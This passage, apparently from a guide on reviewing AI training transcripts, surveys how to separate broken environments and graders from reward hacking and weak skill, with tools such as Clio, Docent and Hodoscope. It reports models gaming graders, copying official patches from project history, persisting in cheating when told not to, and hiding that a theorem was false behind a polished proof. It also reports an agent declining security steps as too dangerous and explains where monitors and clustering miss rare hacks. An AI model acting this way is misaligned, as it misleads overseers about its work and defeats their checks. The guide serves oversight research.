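The rule fails for rare behaviour. If a reader stops after 20 rollouts in a row with nothing new, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts has an 82% chance of being absent from all 20. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a reviewer needs about 75 clean transcripts to rule out a flaw that occurs in 5% or more of transcripts, assuming that human readers catch 80% of real cases. Saturation is therefore a good reason to switch to another method, but it doesn't show that a run is clean. It also applies only to the environments in the batch, because a new environment can have its own faults.

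### Four causes that look alike in the score

A reward of zero can come from a broken environment, a faulty grader, a failed reward hack or a lack of skill. When a model passes undeservedly, the environment may have leaked the answer, the grader may be too lenient, or the model may have cheated. A reader can usually tell any two of these causes apart with a specific check.

| Which of the two? | Check | Interpretation |
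|---|---|---|
| Broken environment or faulty grader | Run a reference solution | If it can't finish, the environment is broken. If it finishes correctly and scores low, the grader is at fault. |
| Broken environment or lack of skill | Repair the suspected fault and rerun the prompt several times | A clear rise in success points to the environment, and no change points to skill. |
| Broken environment or reward hack | Make the honest route work and rerun | If the model takes it, the shortcut was a way around the fault. If the shortcut persists, it is a hack. |
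| Faulty grader or lack of skill | Regrade the saved answer by hand | A correct answer with a low score means a faulty grader. |
| Faulty grader or reward hack | Regrade by hand, then look for steps that only make sense as a way to score | An undeserved pass without such steps is leniency. With them, it is a hack. |
| Reward hack or lack of skill | State the rule explicitly and rerun | If the behaviour stops, the model had probably misread or forgotten the rule. If it continues, a hack is more likely. |

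Regrading by hand is the easiest check to run because it needs only the saved text, and it finds a fair number of faults. *AlphaDiana* drew 60 trajectories from a pool of recorded failures for two people to label. Screening showed that six contained correct or equivalent answers, and the researchers could not resolve the outcomes of nine more.

If the designers wrote the tests around one particular solution, that solution will pass even when the task description leaves out something essential. Mohl and colleagues found that some models on SWE-bench Verified had fixed the bug as described but failed because hidden tests expected, for example, a certain directory name. In such cases it is more useful to ask, as Auriel does, whether you could solve the task with the same context the model had. If you couldn't, the environment needs fixing, whatever the reference solution scores.

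In Auriel's sample trajectory, an agent had to fix an error caused by forward slashes in variable names. It passed all the tests it wrote itself but scored zero on the official ones. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the fix was wrong or the official tests required a naming convention that the task description never mentioned. To find out, the reader has to open the failing test and compare it with the description.

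Whether an environment counts as broken also depends on what the task is meant to test. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task. A GPT-5.4 judge often flagged the resulting errors as tool failures, and a human reader who skipped the task description could easily make the same mistake.

Rerunning a prompt takes more work and requires a checkpoint close to the weights that produced the original. It also requires several attempts before and after the repair, since one success may be luck. Verma made a repair of this kind when he raised his search agent's turn limit.

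When the answer is "hack", there is usually an environment or grader to fix as well, and the reader should note the two separately.

Hacks are hardest to distinguish from a lack of skill. METR describes a task that allowed only a small subset of a library's operations. Models often used forbidden operations, and the scorer didn't always catch them, so the scores were very high. METR left this task out of its count of hacks because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had forgotten it. In another task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were available and wrote code to read them. METR did count those runs because it thought training had probably instilled the habit, but it acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

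METR also ran two checks on clearer cases. It asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks did match. METR then added instructions to a task prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. Most runs still contained a plan to hack, which is hard to explain by saying that the model forgot the rule.

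The four causes don't cover every case. In the worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a model scored unexpectedly low on computer security exercises. Reading the transcripts by hand showed that in several cases the agent had declined key steps, often describing them as too dangerous. Those runs are weak evidence of its skill, even though the environment and grader may have worked perfectly.

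### One transcript, two findings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reproduces a training transcript that rewards a close reading. The company came across such episodes while reviewing a sample of training behaviour with Docent and Clio, another tool for analysing transcripts in bulk. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorem states that for all real numbers x, y and z,

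6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

The grader was presumably the Lean checker, which accepts a proof or rejects it. To predict a good solution, the reader can try some algebra. Write s for x + y + z, and t for √(3(x² + y² + z²)). The left side equals 3s² − t², the right side equals s² + st, and the inequality rearranges to

(2s + t)(s − t) ≤ 0

Since t is never smaller than s, the second factor is never positive. The inequality therefore holds whenever 2s + t is at least zero, which includes every case where s is zero or more. It can fail when s is negative. At x = y = z = −1, the left side is 6 × 3 = 18, and the right side is (−3)(−3 + √9) = (−3)(0) = 0. Since 18 is greater than 0, the theorem is false. Whoever wrote the task probably left out a condition, such as requiring x, y and z to be nonnegative.

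The model's final answer is a superficially reasonable proof attempt that mentions no problem. Its reasoning, however, contains the same counterexample and concludes that the theorem is false. The model considers telling the user, wonders whether it has made a mistake, and again concludes that the theorem is false. It considers using the Lean keyword "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, and plans to add a comment that the theorem appears to be false. It then drops the comment, reasoning that the user might not like comments, and writes what it calls a "clean proof attempt".

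The first finding is that the task is impossible. The statement is false as written, so no reference solution can exist. The model found the counterexample, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the failure, and a checker that rejects the proof is working correctly. Researchers can fix the task by adding the missing condition, then rerun the prompt, which would also show whether the model can prove the true version.

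The second finding is that the model hid what it had worked out. This doesn't explain the score, and correcting the theorem wouldn't fix the behavior. A reader who wrote "impossible task" and moved on would have missed it. The way to follow up is to read other rollouts on impossible tasks and see how often the model reports the problem. If every rollout in this group failed, the task taught the model nothing, so the habit probably came from somewhere else.

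Anthropic cut the proof from the published transcript, so readers can't see whether it contained the placeholder, which would have been a partial admission. The company also doesn't say how many such episodes it found. One transcript is enough to establish by arithmetic that the task is broken, but not how often the model conceals what it knows.

### The case for and against reading by hand

People who recommend reading by hand mostly argue that scores cover only the output. Auriel points out that a model can reason well, get lucky or find a shortcut and receive the same score, and that nobody can write a detector for behaviour they have never seen. METR's experience supports this. Its staff first read o3's unusually high-scoring runs on a set of AI research tasks and found reward hacking in three task families. They then read every run in those families and found far more examples, because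 many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't scored highly.

Auriel reads about ten trajectories in a sitting, which is far too few to reveal most rare faults.

Another objection is that readers can miss problems in the transcripts they read. Mohl and colleagues report that some of the flaws their judges found were difficult or impossible for human reviewers to identify without help. According to METR, problems can be easy to recognize by hand when a model describes its strategy, but otherwise recognizing them can take familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code. METR expects this to get harder as models become more capable, and worries that it may lose confidence in its own manual reviews.

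Readers also tend to see what they expect. Someone who has just heard that a run is full of hacks will probably find some. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* therefore advises that people who label transcripts should ideally not know what result the researcher hopes for or have seen an automatic scanner's output. Researchers who check their own scanners should also shuffle the samples.

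Even careful readers disagree, and quite often. Published studies usually measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *AlphaDiana*, two people independently checked 42 failed trajectories for 17 kinds of error and agreed on 86.8% of the 714 yes-or-no decisions. Most errors are absent from most trajectories, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.472. The published figures imply that both readers marked only about 38% of the errors that at least one of them marked, so two reviewers of the same rollouts could produce quite different lists of faults.

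Other studies report similar levels of agreement. When three annotators in *AlphaDiana* sorted steps into six types, such as planning or verification, their average kappa was 0.470. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 agent traces on six dimensions, and their agreement rate was 70% on one part of the data and 67% on the other. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, which it attributes largely to borderline cases and to reviewers interpreting detailed failure types differently. That figure may not measure agreement between humans alone, because a language model was one of the reviewers in part of the study.

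*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for two annotators who reviewed failed runs by coding agents. However, both annotators started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a shared draft can increase agreement without improving accuracy. The draft may not explain the whole gap, since the labels and tasks differ too. In *AlphaDiana*, annotators who could see a machine's suggestion agreed with one another only slightly more than those who couldn't (67.7% against 63.2%), though they were labelling a different set of steps.

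It helps to have a second person read part of each batch independently before the two readers discuss it. One careful reader is usually enough for objective matters, such as whether a command failed. When readers disagree, the definition they are applying often needs work, and the disputed rollouts make good examples for the revised version.

A graded scale also helps, because it lets reviewers record doubtful cases separately. Mohl and colleagues used four levels: no evidence of a flaw, ambiguous evidence, a clear flaw that doesn't seem to affect the result, and a clear flaw that does. Their graders discussed ambiguous cases together. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a web application with a secret key that it appeared to have memorised from its training data. The grader wasn't sure whether this was a leaked answer or fair use of public knowledge, and recorded it as ambiguous. Reviewers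 can then report a count with and without such cases to show how much the result depends on judgement.

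## Summarising and clustering thousands of rollouts

A person can read tens or hundreds of rollouts by hand, which leaves most of a large run unread. A language model can read the rest, write a line or two about each rollout, and sort those lines into groups, so that a person browses a few hundred group names instead of 100,000 transcripts. Nobody has to describe a behaviour in advance, so the method suits a reviewer who doesn't yet know what is wrong, but the reviewer sees only what the model wrote down.

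### How Clio builds its clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic built to study what people use its Claude assistant for. Anthropic has used it on samples of up to 2.3 million conversations without staff reading them. The same method would work on rollouts with few changes.

Clio starts by extracting attributes, called facets, from each conversation. A program can compute some, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model writes an answer of at most two sentences to a fixed question, such as what task the user wanted done.

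A second model then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm groups these lists, treating each one as a point. It places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands.

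To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

A thousand cluster names are too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the names, gathers them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader headings for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate headings, assigns each cluster to the best one, and renames each heading to fit the clusters under it. Clio repeats the process until the top level is short. In the paper's cost example, 1,000 clusters go under 100 headings, and those 100 headings go under 10 broader ones.

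An analyst can then explore the result as a tree or a map and colour the clusters by another facet. For rollouts, useful facets would be reward, environment and training step. A cluster with a high average reward and a description that has little to do with the task would be a good place to start reading.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. At the same 2024 prices, summarising Yan and colleagues' 6,400 Diplomacy games, at 50,000 tokens each, would cost about $81, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for a small project.

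### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Raters compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Nearly all the cluster names fitted the clusters' contents.

The researchers also ran the pipeline on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. Clio filed 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations under the correct heading out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, which had 18 headings. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the headings.

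These tests are good evidence that Clio describes a dataset's common contents correctly. They are weaker evidence that it can discover unknown or rare topics, because the researchers supplied the headings and each covered nearly a thousand conversations on average. When Clio devised its own headings, it put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics into a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so the size of one cluster can understate how common that behaviour is.

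The main fault raters found was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. Rollouts are often much longer than chats, and a coding agent's rollout may contain dozens of separate actions, any of which could be the important one.

### How the summary question decides what can be found

A summary can be accurate and still omit what a reviewer needs. In the Django rollout that Mohl and colleagues printed, the agent opened the official fix in the project's history and later submitted the same patch. The three summaries below are invented for illustration, but all would be true of that rollout.

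| Question for the summarising model | Possible summary | Likely neighbours in the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Fix a bug in a web framework | Other repairs to web software |
| Did the agent succeed? | It submitted a patch that passed the tests | Other passes, honest or not |
| Where did the solution come from? | It copied a patch from the project's history | Other copied solutions |

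Only the third question would reveal the copying, because the clustering algorithm groups the summaries, not the transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues note the same effect in their system, where asking about a conversation's topic places different conversations close together than asking about the user's prompting style. It therefore makes sense to ask several questions about the same rollouts, including at least one about how the agent got its answer.

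Clio's standard instructions, which require the model to omit all proper nouns to protect users' privacy, would also need changing. Rollouts from synthetic tasks seldom need that protection, and the name of a file the agent edited may be the best evidence that it tampered with the tests.

Even when asked the right question, a model can miss an exploit that looks like ordinary work. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used "git log" to retrieve the official patch from a project's history. The model rated the action as not suspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

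### Docent and the InterCode repair

Docent lets users ask more of their own questions. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes four functions in the first release. Docent summarises the main steps of each transcript and any surprising moments, with links to the passages. It searches all transcripts for a pattern that the user describes in ordinary language, and it clusters the results. To cluster them, it extracts a short text on how each transcript matches the query, then a large model proposes categories and a smaller one assigns the texts to them. The user can also edit a transcript at a chosen point and rerun the agent from there, using saved snapshots of the agent's virtual machine.

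Meng and colleagues tried this on InterCode, a set of computer security exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 68.6% of 395 attempts, five at each of 79 tasks. They asked Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck and noticed that many tools were missing. They then asked it to cluster the tools the agent had tried to use but couldn't. After they installed 14 packages and switched on network access, the success rate rose to 78%, or about 37 more successes.

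In the introduction to their report, the team credits the gain to the packages alone, but they changed the packages and network access at the same time. At least one task needed a download from the internet, so network access probably accounts for some of the improvement. Either way, the score depended partly on the set-up and not only on skill.

Eleven tasks still had no successes. Meng and colleagues examined them by hand and found that four were broken. In one, the recorded answer had a backslash error. In another, the agent had to look up the owner of an internet address, and the owner had changed since the task was written. The other two required the agent to see images, which its tools didn't allow.

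The team used the editing function for the other seven tasks, which were sound. The agent solved five of them after hints or corrections, such as a suggestion to consider another number encoding or a reminder to look at a file named "hidden". It failed the remaining two whatever the team tried. A success after a hint shows which step the agent was missing, which is hard to establish by reading, but it doesn't show that the agent could have solved the task alone.

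Editing can also test a suspected cause. In AgentHarm, Claude refused a request after seeing a file path that revealed the test. When Meng and colleagues shortened "benchmark/harmful_tools" in that path to "tools" and resumed the run, Claude complied. On Cybench, another set of security exercises, a search for unintended shortcuts found an agent that had read the answer from an exposed configuration file. With the answer removed, the agent failed all ten attempts.

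Zhong and colleagues class Docent among tools that require an investigator to have a behaviour in mind already, which seems only partly right because a query can be very vague. Meng and colleagues asked whether the agent had done anything irrelevant to the task, and Docent returned ten examples in which GPT-4o, stuck on a problem, had drifted into gibberish, including remarks about "chestnut facts". Nobody would have thought to search for that behaviour. But vague queries also produce more errors, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives".

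### Plans that a person can check

As of 2026, Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends the original search-and-cluster procedure as the main way to use Docent. Instead, the user describes a question to a coding agent such as Claude Code, and the agent writes an analysis plan, a short program that the user can inspect before any model reads a transcript.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) gives the reason for the change: coding agents can analyse transcripts quickly, but they may parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick unrepresentative examples, and none of this is visible in the finished report. A plan makes the method visible by dividing it into query steps and reading steps. A query step selects or counts records with a database command. A reading step sends the selected material to a language model, which returns a summary or a structured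 judgement with citations to the text it received.

In an example script from Transluce, a query selects 100 transcripts, and a reading step makes a separate model call for each one, producing one or two sentences on any mistakes the agent made. Another query gathers the answers into one row, which a final reading step can group in a single call. The user can then cluster again within each group until the categories are specific enough to act on. This approach divides large clusters into smaller ones, whereas Clio starts with small clusters and builds its hierarchy upwards.

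In a demonstration, Transluce used a plan to find cheating on SWE-rebench, a set of software tasks, in about 15 minutes. The plan selected 200 successful runs and used GPT-5.5 to read each one. The plan's first few lines show this selection, so a reviewer can see that the search left out failed attempts to cheat, which matter in training.

The citations make claims easier to check, but Transluce warns that each step can cite only material it received directly. In the example script, the final grouping step receives summaries, so its citations lead to summaries and not to transcripts. To confirm that agents made a certain mistake, a reader has to open the cited summary, follow the summary's citation to the transcript, and read the passage there.

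The wording of a step can also produce false findings. According to Transluce's *Best Practices*, a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if it isn't valid. The guide recommends asking the model for data about each transcript rather than for confirmation of a hypothesis. For example, it would be safer to record how many files are explored in every rollout and compare the totals than to ask whether one model explores fewer files than another.

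Simple records, such as whether a run timed out, sometimes explain a result better than reading transcripts does. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In an account on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce traces the gap to time-outs, which affected 49% of GPT-5.1 Codex's runs and 29% of GPT-5 Codex's.

### Summaries of summaries

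A single grouping call can hold a few hundred or a few thousand short summaries, but not all the summaries from a whole training run. Recursive summarisation deals with this by summarising the summaries in batches, then summarising the results, and repeating until the text is short enough to read.

Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts and a model writes a 100-token summary of each, for a total of 10 million tokens. If each further call reduces 100 summaries to one of the same length, the next layer has 1,000 summaries and the one after that has 10. A person can read those 10 in a few minutes, but each covers 10,000 rollouts.

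Every layer loses some information. If each layer independently kept a given event with a hypothetical probability of 0.7, the event would survive two layers with probability 0.49 and three with probability 0.34. To give the event a 90% chance of surviving three layers, each layer would have to keep it about 96.5% of the time.

Common behaviours are more likely to survive summarisation because they have more chances to be mentioned. Under the same assumption, a behaviour that occurs in three rollouts, each in a different batch, has an 87% chance of at least one mention surviving two layers. The assumption probably overstates how often rare events survive, though. A first-layer summary describes a single rollout, so a strange action stands out. At the second layer, the same action is one line among a hundred, and a model summarising the batch briefly may well omit it.

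Errors can also pass from one layer of summaries to the next. If a first-layer summary wrongly reports that an agent edited the tests, the model at the next layer has no transcript to check it against. Counts become vague too, since "several agents" might mean three or thirty. Counting with a database query is safer, as is keeping each rollout's identifier attached to whatever the summaries report about it. A separate list of odd events, passed up unchanged from the first layer, would keep them from being dropped for lack of space.

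### Why clustering hides single cases

Clustering causes a similar loss. The k-means algorithm assigns every rollout to the nearest centre, even a rollout unlike any other. Claude then names each cluster after reading 50 randomly chosen summaries. If the model tampered with its grader in one rollout in a cluster of 1,000, there is a 5% chance that Claude reads that rollout's summary. Even then, the tampering probably won't affect the name, because the instructions require a name that reflects most of the summaries, "rather than reflecting only one or two". The reviewer sees a name like "fix failing tests in Python projects" and doesn't look further.

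Clio then removes small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio can leak private information, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic turns this filter off when using Clio to look for abuse. Anyone adapting the method to rollouts should do the same, and the smallest clusters are worth reading first, because a hack that has just appeared will be in few rollouts.

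Removing the filter doesn't solve the underlying problem. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Clustering is better at finding patterns that look harmless in any one record. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts. The stylistic shortcuts that Wang and colleagues studied might show up similarly.

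### Finding unusual actions without describing them

Hodoscope, a tool Zhong and colleagues released in 2026, searches for actions that are common in one group of rollouts and uncommon in others. The groups might come from different models on the same tasks, or from the same model on different tasks. The tool does not classify actions as bad.

Hodoscope first splits each rollout into individual actions, meaning tool calls with their results. A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out project-specific names, which would otherwise make the actions cluster by project. Hodoscope then embeds the descriptions and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

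For each group g, the software estimates the density f_g(p) of its actions at every point p on the map. With K groups, the difference between group g and the average of the others is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over all other groups h] / (K − 1)

A high Δ marks a region where actions from group g are common and those from other groups are rare. The reader can click on points there to read the actions, or work through a ranked list. Hodoscope's ranking favours actions that have a high Δ and lie far from those already listed, to limit near-duplicates.

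Zhong and colleagues tested it on about 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how many actions a reader would go through before reaching one that matched a strict rule for known misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten random halves of the data.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
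| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with cheaper, older models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope needed 6 to 23 times fewer reads than random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and the summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. A standard clustering method that looked for actions unlike those of the other groups did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers tuned it using the answers.

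The misbehaviour on ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench was already known, but the Commit0 result was new. Commit0 tests whether agents can rewrite code that was removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code, and a cluster of commands for reading that history stood out in the rollouts of one model, MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each, but those drops could partly be chance. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks, so each drop may amount to two tasks. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because the researchers could see from its actions that it copied the code.

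The target behaviour in these tests was fairly common. It made up 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench and 2.0% on SWE-bench, so a reader sampling actions at random would have found it within a hundred or so. Nobody has shown that the method finds behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 actions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster.

The method also needs a suitable comparison group, which for a training run could be the starting model's rollouts on the same prompts or rollouts from another environment. A behaviour that is equally common in both groups would not stand out, so comparing environments would not reveal a fault that affects all of them. Hodoscope examines tool calls, so it would probably miss cases like the Lean rollout in which the model concealed that a theorem was false, because the evidence was in the reasoning.

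Researchers who find a behaviour through clustering can add examples of it to a judge's prompt, but this doesn't always improve the judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's prompt and measured the probability that it would rate a random hacked rollout as more suspicious than a random honest one. For GPT-4o-mini this rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini it fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest rollouts, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of hacks with the examples, down from 86% without them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus too narrowly on those particular hacks.

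## Finding what changed over the course of training

Clusters describe what a set of rollouts contains, but in a training run it is often more useful to know which behaviours became more or less common, because training may be reinforcing the ones that grow. An increase can matter even when every instance looks harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit became hard to miss only across several generations of models, and it did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric.

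When a reviewer already suspects a behaviour, the comparison is simple. In a hypothetical run, a reviewer reads 200 early and 200 late rollouts and counts how many end with an offer of further help. The count is 12 early (6%) and 30 late (15%), a rise of 9 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

SE = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.030

so the 95% range runs from about 3 to 15 points. If the behaviour had stayed equally common, a gap this large would appear in roughly 3 comparisons out of 1,000 (p = 0.0033).

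That calculation treats the rollouts as independent. If each set of 200 comes from 50 prompts with four rollouts each, and the correlation within a prompt is 0.5, each set gives about as much information as 80 independent rollouts. The range then runs from just below zero to 18 points, so the rise could be chance. Differences in the mix of tasks can also distort the comparison, since a behaviour common in coding will seem to grow if the late sample happens to contain more coding. Using the same prompts at both stages removes that problem.

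A reviewer who doesn't yet suspect anything needs a way to generate candidates.

### Two runs of Diplomacy

Yan and colleagues looked for candidates in the Diplomacy games, where seven players compete for territory and negotiate in free text before they move. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, to play France, at a total cost of about $30,000. The agent earned 1.0 for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained, was penalised 1.0 for each one it lost, and earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases. It also received some smaller bonuses and penalties.

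One run improved and the other levelled off. The main analysis used 900 of the 6,400 games, all from the run that improved, with six games taken from each of six groups at each training step.

The researchers analysed the games in two ways, one of which used layered summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each game from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then combined the 36 summaries from each training step into one of about 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 then generated 14 hypotheses from the 50 step-level summaries across both runs, such as that the agent increasingly prioritised attacks on Germany. Because each of these summaries covers a single step, they preserve the order of training, whereas ordinary recursive summarisation could mix early games with late ones. However, each one compresses about 1.8 million tokens of play into about 10,000.

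### Reading transcripts with a sparse autoencoder

The other analysis used a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder converts that list, x, into a much longer one, z, in which most entries are zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training sets the values of W and b, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding x from z and non-zero entries in z. As a result, each entry of z, called a feature, often tracks one describable pattern, such as references to Napoleon.

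The activations can come from a model other than the one under review. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed text through a separate "reader" model and used its features as thousands of labels for the text. To compare two sets of documents, they calculated the share of documents in each set that contained each feature, then subtracted one share from the other. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models. They also used the method to study how successive OpenAI models had changed. Producing hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

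A reader can label a pattern only if it has a usable feature for it. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the supplier's removal of many harmful features may explain the gap. A safety reviewer would particularly want those features.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead trains an autoencoder on the activations of the model under study. It pools activations from the base model and every checkpoint, so each feature keeps the same meaning throughout. Artificially strengthening the features that training had changed gave the base model about 80% of the performance gain from training. This is evidence about the model's internal workings, but the method requires the checkpoints, whereas a separate reader model needs only saved transcripts.

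Yan and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to read the games, with an autoencoder of about 262,000 features. They split each game into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens and kept up to 100 of the strongest features per token, which gave about 6 billion values in all. They considered only the agent's text, because changes in the other players' messages or the board updates would be weak evidence about the agent.

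For each game, the researchers reduced a feature's values to one number in four ways: whether the feature appeared at all, its maximum, its mean and its sum. They then correlated each number with the training step, using two measures. One, Spearman correlation, ranks the games by that number and by training step and measures how well the two rankings agree, so it detects a consistent rise or fall even when the change isn't linear.

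A language model wrote a description of each leading feature and rated how interesting it was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers dropped features rated below 3 and had a language model group the rest by theme. It put four features about Napoleon, empire and titles into a single "imperial" group. Two of the four, for "empire" and "royal titles", rose sharply at step 13. Keyword counts changed in much the same way, which is good evidence that the features were tracking real text.

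Many of the correlations will look impressive by chance, because eight scores for each of 262,000 features make about two million of them. About 60% of the features rose with training step, which may reflect a general change, such as how much the agent wrote, since a summed score grows with the length of the text. All 900 games come from one run, with only 25 successive versions of the weights. Anything that drifted in that run will correlate with training step, and a second run might have drifted differently.

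### Expert ratings and the early-or-late test

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each was helpful for understanding training and clear enough to apply to new examples.

Yan and colleagues also tested hypotheses with three language models as judges. Each judge saw two passages of 250 tokens, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and had to say which came earlier. The judge then answered again with a hypothesis as a hint. A hypothesis counted as significant if accuracy rose and McNemar's test gave p below 0.05. McNemar's test uses only the answers that the hint changed. If the hint is useless, changes from wrong to right should be about as common as changes from right to wrong.

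| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Significant with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |

The experts liked the summary hypotheses best, but these did worst with the judges. Much of the grouped features' apparent success comes from how the researchers chose the passages. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, they picked the late passage because the feature was active in it, but drew the early one at random.

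Suppose royal titles appear in 10% of both early and late passages, so their frequency hasn't changed. The chosen late passage always contains a title, but the random early passage contains one only 10% of the time. A judge who has read that royal titles increase will pick the passage with the title as the late one. This is correct in the 90% of pairs where only the late passage has a title. In the other 10%, both passages have one and the judge has to guess, which brings accuracy to 95%. With two random passages, the same judge would score 50%.

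If titles had risen from 5% to 20% of passages, a judge comparing two random passages would be right only about 57.5% of the time, because most pairs would contain no titles. On the chosen pairs, the judge would be right 97.5% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had changed. The test therefore mainly shows that a judge can recognise a behaviour from its description. Only the correlation with training step can provide evidence that the behaviour grew.

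Yan and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing passages. For summary hypotheses, the average gain in accuracy was 8.3 points either way, and for single features it fell only from 8.0 to 7.0. They published no comparison for grouped features, whose listed gains range from 34 to 53 points. Grouping may also have helped with recognition in particular, because the grouping instructions asked for concrete descriptions with quoted words and phrases.

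Agreement between the judges rose from a kappa of 0.04 to 0.61 when they had a hint. The researchers read this as a sign that the hypotheses carry a real signal, but judges who all follow the same hint would also agree. Pooling their answers makes the results look more certain than they are, because three judges reading the same pair don't provide three independent tests. The counts are also hard to check, because none of the single features or summary hypotheses listed individually in the paper's results table reaches p < 0.05.

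The comparison between single and grouped features is better supported. Only the grouped features had been filtered for interest, which could have explained why more of the groups were significant. When the researchers filtered the single features too, more of them were significant, but still fewer than among the groups. Removing the filter before grouping made little difference.

### Whether the hypotheses helped people

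In a second user study, 32 volunteers attempted the same early-or-late task. They gave 277 answers on 18 hypotheses, some with a hint and some without. Without a hint, they were right 48% of the time, which is about chance.

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to territory ("my area", "your area") | Features | 100% | +52 |
| Growing focus on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
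| Imperial role-play | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% | −15 |
| Growing deception in diplomacy | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Switching to foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
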